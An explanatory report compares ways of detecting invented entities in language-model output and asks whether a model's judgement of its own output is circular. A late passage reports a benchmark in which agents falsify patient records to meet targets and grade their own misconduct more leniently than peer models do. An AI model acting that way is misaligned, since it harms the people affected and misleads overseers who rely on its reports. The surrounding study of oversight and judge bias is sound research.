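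As with token scores, averaging can hide a single doubtful item. If a model gives four facts a confidence of 0.9 each and an invented date 0.1, the average is 0.74. The study reports results only for whole responses, so it doesn't show how often the lowest-rated triple is the false one.

### Why a safety score doesn't measure existence

A program can also ask a model to rate how harmful its answer is, for example from 0 for harmless to 10 for dangerous. This safety score may help decide whether to show the answer, but it doesn't measure whether the entities in the answer are real. The invented *Nature* paper by Alvarez and Lindqvist from the earlier example would rate 0, because citing it in an answer about language models is harmless. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would rate 10, even though every chemical in them exists. If a model rates all the references in a bibliography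 0, every comparison between a real and an invented one is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

Error and harm overlap in some fields. Obeso and colleagues describe a treatment plan that Llama-3.3-70B wrote for a woman with mania three days after giving birth. The lithium dose was too low for acute mania, and the plan overstated how safe the drug is during breastfeeding. A safety rating might flag this plan, but only if the model giving the rating knows the right dose. Asking that model whether the dose is correct would use the same knowledge and also show which detail is wrong.

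This overlap could make a safety score look like a hallucination detector in a badly designed test. Suppose a test has 100 medical entities, 30 of them hallucinated, and 100 entities from film biographies, 10 of them hallucinated. A model rates every medical entity 4 for harm and every film entity 1. The AUROC over the whole test is 0.66, similar to some of the real detectors above. Within each subject it is 0.5, so an editor could use the score to identify the subject where errors are more common, but not to find which drug names or film titles are invented. Anyone comparing safety scores with entity checks should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each subject.

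If the rating instructions list misinformation as a kind of harm, the score will partly depend on whether the answer is true, but a high score won't show whether the model judged the answer false or dangerous. None of the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet uses a safety score.

### Do models decline when they don't know?

Ideally, a model would predict that it was likely to get a name wrong before writing it. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, without being shown an answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but models trained only on trivia scored 0.62 on mathematics problems and 0.61 on a story-completion test.

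Chat models can reply that they don't know. Bang and colleagues tested this in HalluLens with questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" and a printer brand called "JetPrintIMIO". A model fails if it responds as though the thing were real. Since a model could pass by declining every question, they also asked short questions with answers on Wikipedia, which the models had probably seen in training.

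| Model | Accepted an invented thing as real | Declined a question with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.4% | 7.8% |

Llama-3.1-405B rarely accepted an invented entity as real, but it also declined to answer more than half of the questions with known answers. GPT-4o nearly always attempted those questions and accepted many more invented entities. How often a model declines to answer doesn't fully explain the difference, since Claude 3 Sonnet declined questions with known answers as often as Llama-3.1-405B but accepted about five times as many invented entities. All of these models date from 2024.

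Leading models of 2026 have been tested on real but obscure facts. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had an automated system write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One example, given in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

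Another model sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Two scores follow:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index ranges from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

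Other tests define the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which checks whether a response fits the description of an entity, divides hallucinations by all responses except those in which the model declined to answer. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 50% under the AA-Omniscience formula, 43% as a share of the 70 questions it attempted, and 30% as a share of all questions.

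When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, and the highest, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, according to *All evaluations*, a page where Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, posts current results. The table also includes models from the original paper and from earlier versions of the page. Figures that the sources don't give are calculated from the formulas.

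| Model | Correct | Index | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | −10 | 49 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 20 | 37 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 43 | 24 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 67 | 12 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus, because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time, despite the instruction to admit ignorance. This share is its hallucination rate, and it could be about six points higher or lower because the published figures are rounded.

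The comparison over time is imperfect. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists version 1.1 of the test, so the newer models may not have faced the same questions. The calculation also assumes that the formulas haven't changed. As models improve, the questions they still miss are likely to be harder on average, and a larger share of them may have faulty answer keys. If 2 of every 100 keys were wrong, they could account for 2 of Claude Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers but only 2 of GPT-5's 49.

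The models with the lowest hallucination rates are not the most accurate ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate in the newest results. In an earlier 2026 version, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. In a still earlier version, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that an index of 0 would have ranked fourth among the models they first tested.

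## Which approach does better on the same outputs, and what does combining them gain?

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the texts, labels and error rates differ. Three recent studies avoid this problem by running several detectors on the same outputs, but all three score whole answers rather than entities. Classifiers that use a model's activations do best among detectors that look nothing up. Giving a detector text from the web usually improves its results a little.

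None of the three compares a web lookup with a model's internal signals on single entities. Obeso and colleagues scored entities, but their labels came from web search, so a search-based detector would have agreed with the labels almost by definition.

### The same detectors with and without web text

In *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani took 100 answers from each of three labelled collections. For each answer, a program sent the user's question to Google, opened the first result, and kept the five short extracts closest in meaning to the question.

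Six detectors were run with and without these web extracts. Three are versions of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with five new samples. In the runs with extracts, the prompt that produced those samples included the web text. The other three detectors prompt a model to judge the answer true or false after seeing 1, 5 or 10 examples. About half of the answers are false, so guessing would be right about half the time.

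| Detector | FactAlign: without, with | FactBench: without, with | FELM: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, text similarity | 59%, 61% | 61%, 60% | 56%, 59% |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 67%, 67% | 64%, 69% | 67%, 71% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted comparison | 62%, 65% | 57%, 63% | 69%, 68% |
| True or false, 1 example | 50%, 54% | 62%, 62% | 62%, 63% |
| True or false, 5 examples | 57%, 55% | 53%, 64% | 56%, 59% |
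| True or false, 10 examples | 55%, 59% | 59%, 65% | 59%, 62% |

Web text raised accuracy in 13 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in three, for an average gain of just under three percentage points. Each collection has only 100 answers, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about ten points, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single result.

Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality critically affects performance. This is a plausible explanation for the weaker results, since their program read only one page per question and some sites blocked it. But they didn't test it by varying the retrieval, for example by reading five pages instead of one.

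The abstract also lists uncertainty-based methods, but none of the six detectors uses the probabilities or activations of the model that wrote the answer. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, did all the sampling and judging, while other models, including ChatGPT, wrote the answers. The experiment therefore shows that web text helps a small model check other models' answers, but not how checking against web text compares with using the writing model's own signals.

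### Sixteen detectors that look nothing up

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares 16 detectors on 17 data sets. Every detector receives the same answers, and those that need samples all use the same five. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the data sets.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
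|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe on activations) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (classifier on activations) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Self-evaluation, true or false | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
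| CCS (a direction in the activations) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Using activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. CCS uses them and does worse than just asking the model. The eight detectors that use activations have an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69, depending on the model, almost the same as the 0.65 to 0.68 for those that use probabilities.

SAPLMA also benefits from training on labeled examples from the same data set it is tested on (60% of each set), which a user may not have. In a smaller run that measured cost, with at most 100 examples from each of four data sets, its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same four sets in the full evaluation. The 0.58 is imprecise because the smaller run had few test answers, but a probe trained on only about 60 examples could well do that much worse.

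Asking a larger model for its confidence worked better than comparing its samples in tests by Li and colleagues, although they recommend comparing samples. Across seven data sets, stated confidence averaged 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B, while the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares samples, averaged 0.64. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.70 for SelfCheckGPT. MIND was still well ahead of both for the larger model, at 0.80.

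The weakest detectors probably perform worse than their reported AUROCs suggest. No AUROC in the benchmark is below 0.5, apparently because the researchers used the test labels to choose the direction of each score. Reversing a detector's scores would change an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.58, but a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse them.

### A ranking that depends on the averaging

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers, again scoring each answer as a whole. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three data sets. In the self-evaluation method, the model rates each claim in its answer from 1 to 10. In the self-consistency method, it answers five times and a program measures how closely the answers agree.

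| AUROC | Self-evaluation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 answers pooled | 0.688 | 0.638 |
| Average over model and data set groups | 0.627 | 0.686 |
| TruthfulQA only (93% hallucinated) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Natural Questions only (74% hallucinated) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge only (2.5% hallucinated) | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Self-evaluation does better when all the answers are pooled, but self-consistency does better when each combination of model and data set counts equally. Cherif attributes the reversal to ARC-Challenge, where only 5 of the 200 answers are hallucinated. All five came from one model, so AUROC is undefined for the other three models and the ARC-Challenge result comes from that model alone.

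That group has the same weight as any other in the average, but it can't fully explain self-consistency's lead over self-evaluation. Self-consistency scored 0.778 on it, and no detector scored below 0.307 on any group. Even if self-evaluation had scored 0.307 there, self-consistency would still have a slightly higher average across the other eight groups.

Pooling probably explains more of the reversal. As in the example of medical and film entities, a detector's pooled AUROC rises if it gives higher risk scores to the data sets with more errors. Self-consistency doesn't benefit from this, since its pooled AUROC is no higher than its AUROC on any one of the three data sets. When the data sets are scored separately, self-consistency is ahead on two of the three. The difference between the two group averages isn't statistically significant.

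The study also includes an external check, which retrieves passages and tests whether they support each claim. Its pooled AUROC is 0.454. Cherif had reversed the check's scores, believing they ran backwards, and without the reversal the AUROC would have been 0.546. Cherif concludes that the approach is ineffective for small models. But the check gave nearly every answer a score of about 0.94, so the retrieval or matching step seems to have failed, and the result is weak evidence about external checks that find relevant passages.

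### Looking up only the doubtful entities

One way to combine detectors is to merge several of a model's own signals into one score, though that score still contains no outside evidence. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) tested a commercial product that does this, made by Cleanlab, on six sets of answers based on retrieved documents. The product combines a model's assessment of an answer with the model's probabilities and the agreement between samples. It was among the best two detectors on all six sets, but the study's code is in Cleanlab's own repository, so an independent test would be useful.

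Another design uses an internal score to decide which entities to look up. Suppose a collection of texts contains 10,000 entities, of which 500 are invented, and the lookup matches the labelling pipeline of Obeso and colleagues, with 80.6% recall and a 15.8% false positive rate. Looking up every entity would correctly flag 403 invented ones and wrongly flag 1,501 real ones.

Now put a probe in front of it, with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate. The probe flags 350 of the 500 invented entities and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones, so the lookup has to check only 1,300. It confirms 282 of the invented ones and wrongly flags 150 correct ones. If r and f are the recall and false positive rate of each stage, then

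combined recall = r₁ × r₂ = 0.70 × 0.806 = 56.4%

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ = 0.10 × 0.158 = 1.58%

| Procedure | Lookups | Invented entities caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| Look up everything | 10,000 | 403 | 1,501 | 21% |
| Look up what the probe flags | 1,300 | 282 | 150 | 65% |
| Flag if either objects | 8,700 | 471 | 2,301 | 17% |

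Flagging an entity only when both the probe and the lookup flag it triples the precision of looking up everything, but misses 218 of the 500 invented entities. The probe fails to flag 150 of these, so they are never looked up. Flagging an entity when either stage flags it misses only 29, but produces 2,301 false alarms.

A developer can also lower the probe's threshold so that more entities go to the lookup. If this raised the probe's recall to 90% and its false positive rate to 30%, the lookup would check 3,300 entities, catch 363 invented ones and raise 450 false alarms.

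These figures assume the two stages make independent errors, which is unlikely. A probe tends to flag correct but obscure names, and a search often fails to find those names. If the lookup wrongly rejected 40% of the correct entities the probe passed to it, instead of 15.8%, there would be 380 false alarms and precision would fall to 43%.

The example may also understate recall. The pipeline missed only errors it hadn't selected for checking, so the combination might catch nearly all of the 350 if the probe supplies the entity spans. But the rates come from different texts, so only a test of the two stages together can show how well they work.

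### Retrieving evidence when confidence is low

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Entity-Level Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind, called DRAD, for GPT-3.5. It works while the model writes:

1. Named entity recognition software finds each entity in the output.
2. A program averages the probabilities of the entity's tokens and does the same with their entropies.
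3. If the average probability is too low or the entropy too high, the system treats the entity as hallucinated.
4. It cuts the text off just before the entity and searches Wikipedia, using the surrounding words as the query.
5. The model continues from the cut with the retrieved passages in its prompt.

DRAD leaves the doubtful entity out of its search query, so an invented name can't influence the search. It then lets the model write a new entity, which may also be wrong, instead of comparing the old one with the evidence.

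The table compares retrieval policies on questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles and on yes-or-no questions.

| When the system retrieves | Two-article questions: searches, exact answers | Yes-or-no questions: searches, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0, 22% | 0, 64% |
| Once, before answering | 1, 26% | 1, 65% |
| For every sentence | 9.61, 38% | 5.48, 62% |
| When any token has a low probability | 5.29, 24% | 2.25, 60% |
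| When an entity looks doubtful (DRAD) | 1.40, 39% | 0.53, 76% |

On the two-article questions, DRAD did as well as retrieving for every sentence, with about a seventh of the searches. On the yes-or-no questions, retrieving for every sentence did slightly worse than not retrieving at all, perhaps because irrelevant passages misled the model. Searching selectively may therefore improve answers as well as save money. But the wording of the searches also differs between policies, so the choice of when to search may not explain the whole gain.

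Su and colleagues tested the detector separately on biographies by GPT-3. It reached an "AUC" of 0.893 (they don't specify which curve), against 0.873 for a combination of SelfCheckGPT methods that needs several samples. The labels cover sentences, so the test doesn't show how often DRAD picks the right entity. They acknowledge that the detector struggles to catch errors that a model states confidently, so DRAD would seldom look those up.

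Using doubt about an answer to decide when to retrieve requires a signal that predicts whether retrieval will help. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, evaluated an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and tried to predict when retrieved guidelines would help its answers. In a test on 300 questions with one model, the similarity between the question and the retrieved passages predicted this no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). Perfect predictions would have raised the share of key facts in the answers from 29.7% to 35.4%. Ren suggests using the answering model's confidence or the agreement between its samples instead, which is close to what DRAD does.

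### A sensitive detector followed by a stricter one

In the same evaluation, Ren used a two-stage audit to choose a model for the assistant. Three models each answered 2,989 questions under three prompts, with relevant guideline passages supplied. The audit scored whole answers against those passages, so neither stage used outside sources.

In the first stage, Lynx-70B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, passed or failed each answer. It also failed many answers that were only incomplete or declined to help, and Ren puts its precision at 0.36 to 0.57. GPT-5, which belongs to a different model family from Lynx and the three answering models, then reviewed only the failed answers and sorted them into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions and refusals. Only the first two categories counted as hallucinations.

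For the model and prompt used in the final assistant, GPT-5 confirmed 99 hallucinations, or 3.3% of all answers, and dismissed 33 flags as omissions or refusals. Those counts imply a precision of about 0.75 for Lynx. Across all nine combinations of model and prompt, the published counts imply a precision of 0.47 to 0.93, and Ren doesn't explain why this range is higher than the stated one. Whichever range is right, GPT-5, the second stage, removed many false alarms while reading only about 1% to 11% of the answers.

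The second stage can't catch hallucinations in answers that Lynx passed. To estimate how many were missed, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 passed answers for each combination of model and prompt. Extrapolating from these judgments raised the estimated hallucination rate from 3.3% to 23.1% for the chosen combination, and from 1% to 96% for one with very long answers.

Ren rejects the higher estimates because GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it wasn't in the three supplied passages. This objection is reasonable, but GPT-5 applied the same strict standard to the answers that Lynx failed. The low rates therefore depend on which answers Lynx passed, and are safer for comparing models than for estimating how often each one hallucinates.

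### Cost and delay

Li and colleagues timed their detectors on answers from Llama-3.2-3B, using one graphics processor. The times are averages over four data sets, with up to 100 examples from each.

| Detector | Seconds per run | Extra replies per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 1, very short |
| Self-evaluation | 174 | 1, longer |
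| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 441 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 444 | 5 |

Sampling took about a hundred times as long as reading probabilities that the model had already computed. Once trained, a probe is about as fast as perplexity, but the times in the table don't include collecting its labels. External checks of long responses can be even slower, taking up to almost half an hour each in tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues.

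This is why a probability or a probe makes a better first stage than sampling. If lookups ran one after another, and each took three seconds and cost one cent, checking all 10,000 entities in the example would take over eight hours and cost $100. Checking only the 1,300 that the probe flags would take 65 minutes and cost $13. For a text with 20 entities, the average wait would fall from a minute to about eight seconds. Running lookups in parallel would shorten the wait further but would not lower the cost.

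Cherif proposes routing low-risk answers to a detector that needs little compute and the rest to self-evaluation or self-consistency, which would reduce the average number of model calls from five to three. The expected AUROC is 0.634, lower than the 0.688 for self-evaluation alone. This estimate is a weighted average of the three detectors' separate results, not a measurement of the combined system.

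An editor's time may well cost more than the searches. At two minutes per flag, an editor would need about 63 hours to review the 1,904 flags from looking up everything, and 14 hours to review the 432 flags from the two-stage procedure. In the extra 49 hours, the editor would find 121 more invented entities, or one for every 24 minutes of work. That is probably worthwhile for a court filing, but perhaps not for a rough draft that someone will check again later.

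## Is a model's judgement of its own output circular?

Suppose a model cites a textbook that doesn't exist, and when an editor asks the same model whether the textbook is real, it answers yes. Critics call this a circular trust problem, because the citation and the answer come from the same weights. Whatever falsehood in the weights produced the citation can also produce the answer, in which case the editor becomes more confident without gaining any evidence. A second model may not help, because it probably learned from much the same text and may make the same mistake.

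Some versions of the charge are absolute. Communications of the ACM's *In Large Language Models We Trust* holds that language models have no means of verifying what they generate. That is true of a model without tools if verifying means consulting a source. It is false if it means that nothing in the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, since probes on activations separate the two fairly well. The computing researcher Karin Verspoor made a narrower objection in 2024 to the study that introduced semantic entropy in *Nature*, in which one language model did the task and another graded the results. This "does seem circular, and might be biased", she wrote, as quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*

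The charge combines three claims:

- The check draws on the same knowledge as the answer.
- The check goes wrong on the same items as the answer.
- An evaluation treats a model's verdicts as the ground truth.

Each of these problems can occur without the others. A model may catch most of its own invented entities even without new knowledge, and two models from different companies may approve the same false claim. Faulty labels from a model can distort the measured accuracy of any detector, including one that only looks names up in a registry.

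### How much an approval tells an editor

Shared knowledge matters to an editor only if it makes the checker approve invented entities too often. Suppose a model writes 1,000 entities, of which 200 are invented, and then judges each one. It approves 90% of the real entities, or 720, and 20% of the invented ones, or 40. Of the 760 approved entities, 5.3% are invented, compared with 20% before the check. In general, if b is the base rate,

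share of approved entities that are invented = b × A / (b × A + (1 − b) × R)

where A is the share of invented entities that the checker approves and R is the share of real ones. The table keeps b at 20% and R at 90%.

| Invented entities that the checker approves | Invented among approved | Invented among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

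A checker that approves 80% of invented entities is poor, but its verdicts still give the editor a little information unless it approves real entities at the same rate.

Questioning a model again can provide new information, even with the same weights, because a written answer leaves out most of what the model computed. DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, then as 15 June when asked again. The second answer revealed an uncertainty that the first did not show. A yes-or-no question can also reveal uncertainty if the model wrote a name to which it had given a low probability.

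But if neither the weights nor the prompt contain the right date, asking the model more questions won't produce it. A check can at most reveal that the model is unsure, and its accuracy at doing so seems to be limited. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) estimated the highest AUROC that detectors without access to a model's internals could reach on two sets of questions, and found that the best existing method was already close to it.

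The measured accuracy of self-evaluation spans nearly the whole range in the table. GPT-4 Turbo rejected about 89% of the package names it had invented and approved about 89% of the real ones. If 20% of the names being checked were invented, about 3% of the approved names would be inventions. The weakest result on sentences from long texts was an AUROC of 0.58. A yes-or-no checker with that AUROC that wrongly rejects 10% of real items would approve 74% of invented ones. At the same 20% base rate, 17% of the items it approved would be invented.

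### Is judging easier than writing?

Defenders of self-evaluation reply that judging a statement can be easier than producing one. To write someone's birthday, a model has to pick one date out of 365, while a checker only has to accept or reject a given date. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. For facts like birthdays, a well-calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its misclassification rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as true or false. A model that gets 30% of birthdays wrong when writing them therefore misclassifies at most about 15% of statements in a test where half are true and half are false.

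This result is weaker evidence for self-evaluation than it looks, because the false statements in that test are random wrong dates, and a model's own errors are not random. Suppose a model gives a person's right birthday 70% of the time and one particular wrong date the other 30%. Both dates have a probability far above the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts both. A random wrong date is the one the model gives only once in 364 draws, so the classifier misjudges just 0.14% of the test statements. But it accepts every date the model actually writes, right or wrong, so its approval doesn't help an editor check this model's output.

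The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can detect its own inventions. It also concerns the probabilities of models that have only been pretrained, whereas an editor questions a chat model and reads its reply. If a fact follows no pattern and is missing from the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, the model can neither recall it nor tell whether a claim about it is true.

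Experimental results are also mixed. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), surveys have found no consensus that models reliably fix their own mistakes without an external signal, and earlier work by Huang and colleagues showed that trying to can make reasoning worse. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that do better on a task also judge answers to it more accurately. So judging may be easier than writing on average, but a model is likely to judge poorly in the subjects where it invents the most.

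### Do models favour their own text?

A model could also approve entities it invented because it favours its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. When two models judged the same pairs of summaries, their average preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, which can't happen if both choose by the same standard of quality.

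Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognised their own text, the models' preference for that text rose and fell with recognition. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured another model's summary if it was labelled as their own. The judgements also depended on the order of the summaries. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two were swapped, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

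All three models are long out of date, and later work suggests that much of the apparent favouritism is ignorance. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know which answer is right. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model:

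self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

These are some of the results on reading questions and on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge and test | Chose its own worse answer | Self-preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading | 35.3% | 6.5 |
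| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to the judges' uncertainty, although their abstract gives the same figure for a different quantity. The rows above show a smaller reduction for some judges, but the direction is clear. Hiding the author's identity from the checker would probably help an editor little, because a checker that lacks the relevant fact will approve a plausible invention whoever wrote it.

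Some bias remains, and it may grow with ability. Within the Qwen2.5 family, self-preference on AlpacaEval was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion one and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* likewise found that stronger models show more harmful bias when they are wrong, though they are wrong less often. That study also found that long written reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this after controlling for uncertainty.

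The evidence that models favor their own output is weakest for tasks where a program can check the answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* tested whether a model accepts a program-verified fix to its own draft less readily than a model with no stake in the draft would. The difference was weak or absent in four models. Hallucinated entities fall somewhere between such tasks and summaries, because there is a right answer but the model often can't identify it.

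A test of AI agents measures leniency more directly, though it concerns conduct rather than entities. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks in which breaking a rule would help them meet a target. In one task, an agent could falsify patient records to fill a clinical trial. Four models graded the agents' actions from 0 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as misconduct. The table compares each model's verdicts on its own runs with the median of the other three.

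| Model | Misconduct rate by its own verdicts | By the other three | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 |

Three of the four models graded their own output more leniently than the outside panel did. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were also about 4 points stricter than their peers when grading other models, so general leniency can't explain their self-grades. Gemini was slightly lenient towards all models, which may account for part of its gap with the panel.

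Lenient verdicts can still be informative. The panel found misconduct in 49 of Grok's runs, and Grok itself flagged 46 of them. The published rates imply that it flagged no others. But this result overstates how well self-evaluation would detect hallucinated entities, because Grok's prompt included a record of the agent's actions, while a model judging whether a book exists has only its memory. The panel itself consisted of language models, and no person checked its verdicts.

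### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An editor could avoid self-preference by using another company's model, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

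These rates probably overstate how often two models would invent the same name independently. Someone who doesn't know a birthday has 364 wrong dates to choose from, rather than three. In the earlier study of repeated errors, a second model rarely made the same mistake. But a checker is shown the wrong date and can make the same mistake just by accepting it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a setting closer to this, in which two models judge the same fixed claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

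share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When they read the verdicts from activations with one kind of probe, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table uses these figures for the example with 20% invented entities. Each checker approves 20% of the invented entities and 90% of the real ones, and the calculation assumes that the correlation ρ is the same for both kinds of error.

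| Correlation | Invented entities that both approve | Invented among entities that both approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20.0% | 5.3% |

A second checker with partly shared errors still cuts the share of inventions from 5.3% to between 2% and 3%, though not to the 1.2% that independent errors would give. Choosing a checker from a different model family lowers the share by less than half a percentage point in this example, and Gorbett and colleagues found little or no gain in practice. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate checkers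 matters much more than choosing unrelated ones.

Approval by both models was sometimes very weak evidence that a claim was true. For the worst combinations of models and claims, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts were false. The test paired each claim with its opposite, so half of all the claims tested were false, a far higher share than in most texts.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors,

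effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Where people were divided, some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings, which would overstate how similar their mistakes are. There is less room for opinion about whether a court case exists. Still, an editor shouldn't count nine approvals as nine separate pieces of evidence.

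### When a model writes the answer key

Circularity does the most damage when researchers use a model's verdicts as the labels for scoring a detector. The checker in the first example flags 160 of the 200 invented entities and 80 of the 800 real ones, so its recall is 80% and its precision 67%. If researchers used the checker's own verdicts as the ground truth, both figures would be 100%. Even a checker that guessed would score 100%, as long as it gave the same guesses both times.

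Few researchers would label data with the detector they are testing, but labelling with a related model can produce a milder form of the same error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%, so the judge reversed their order.

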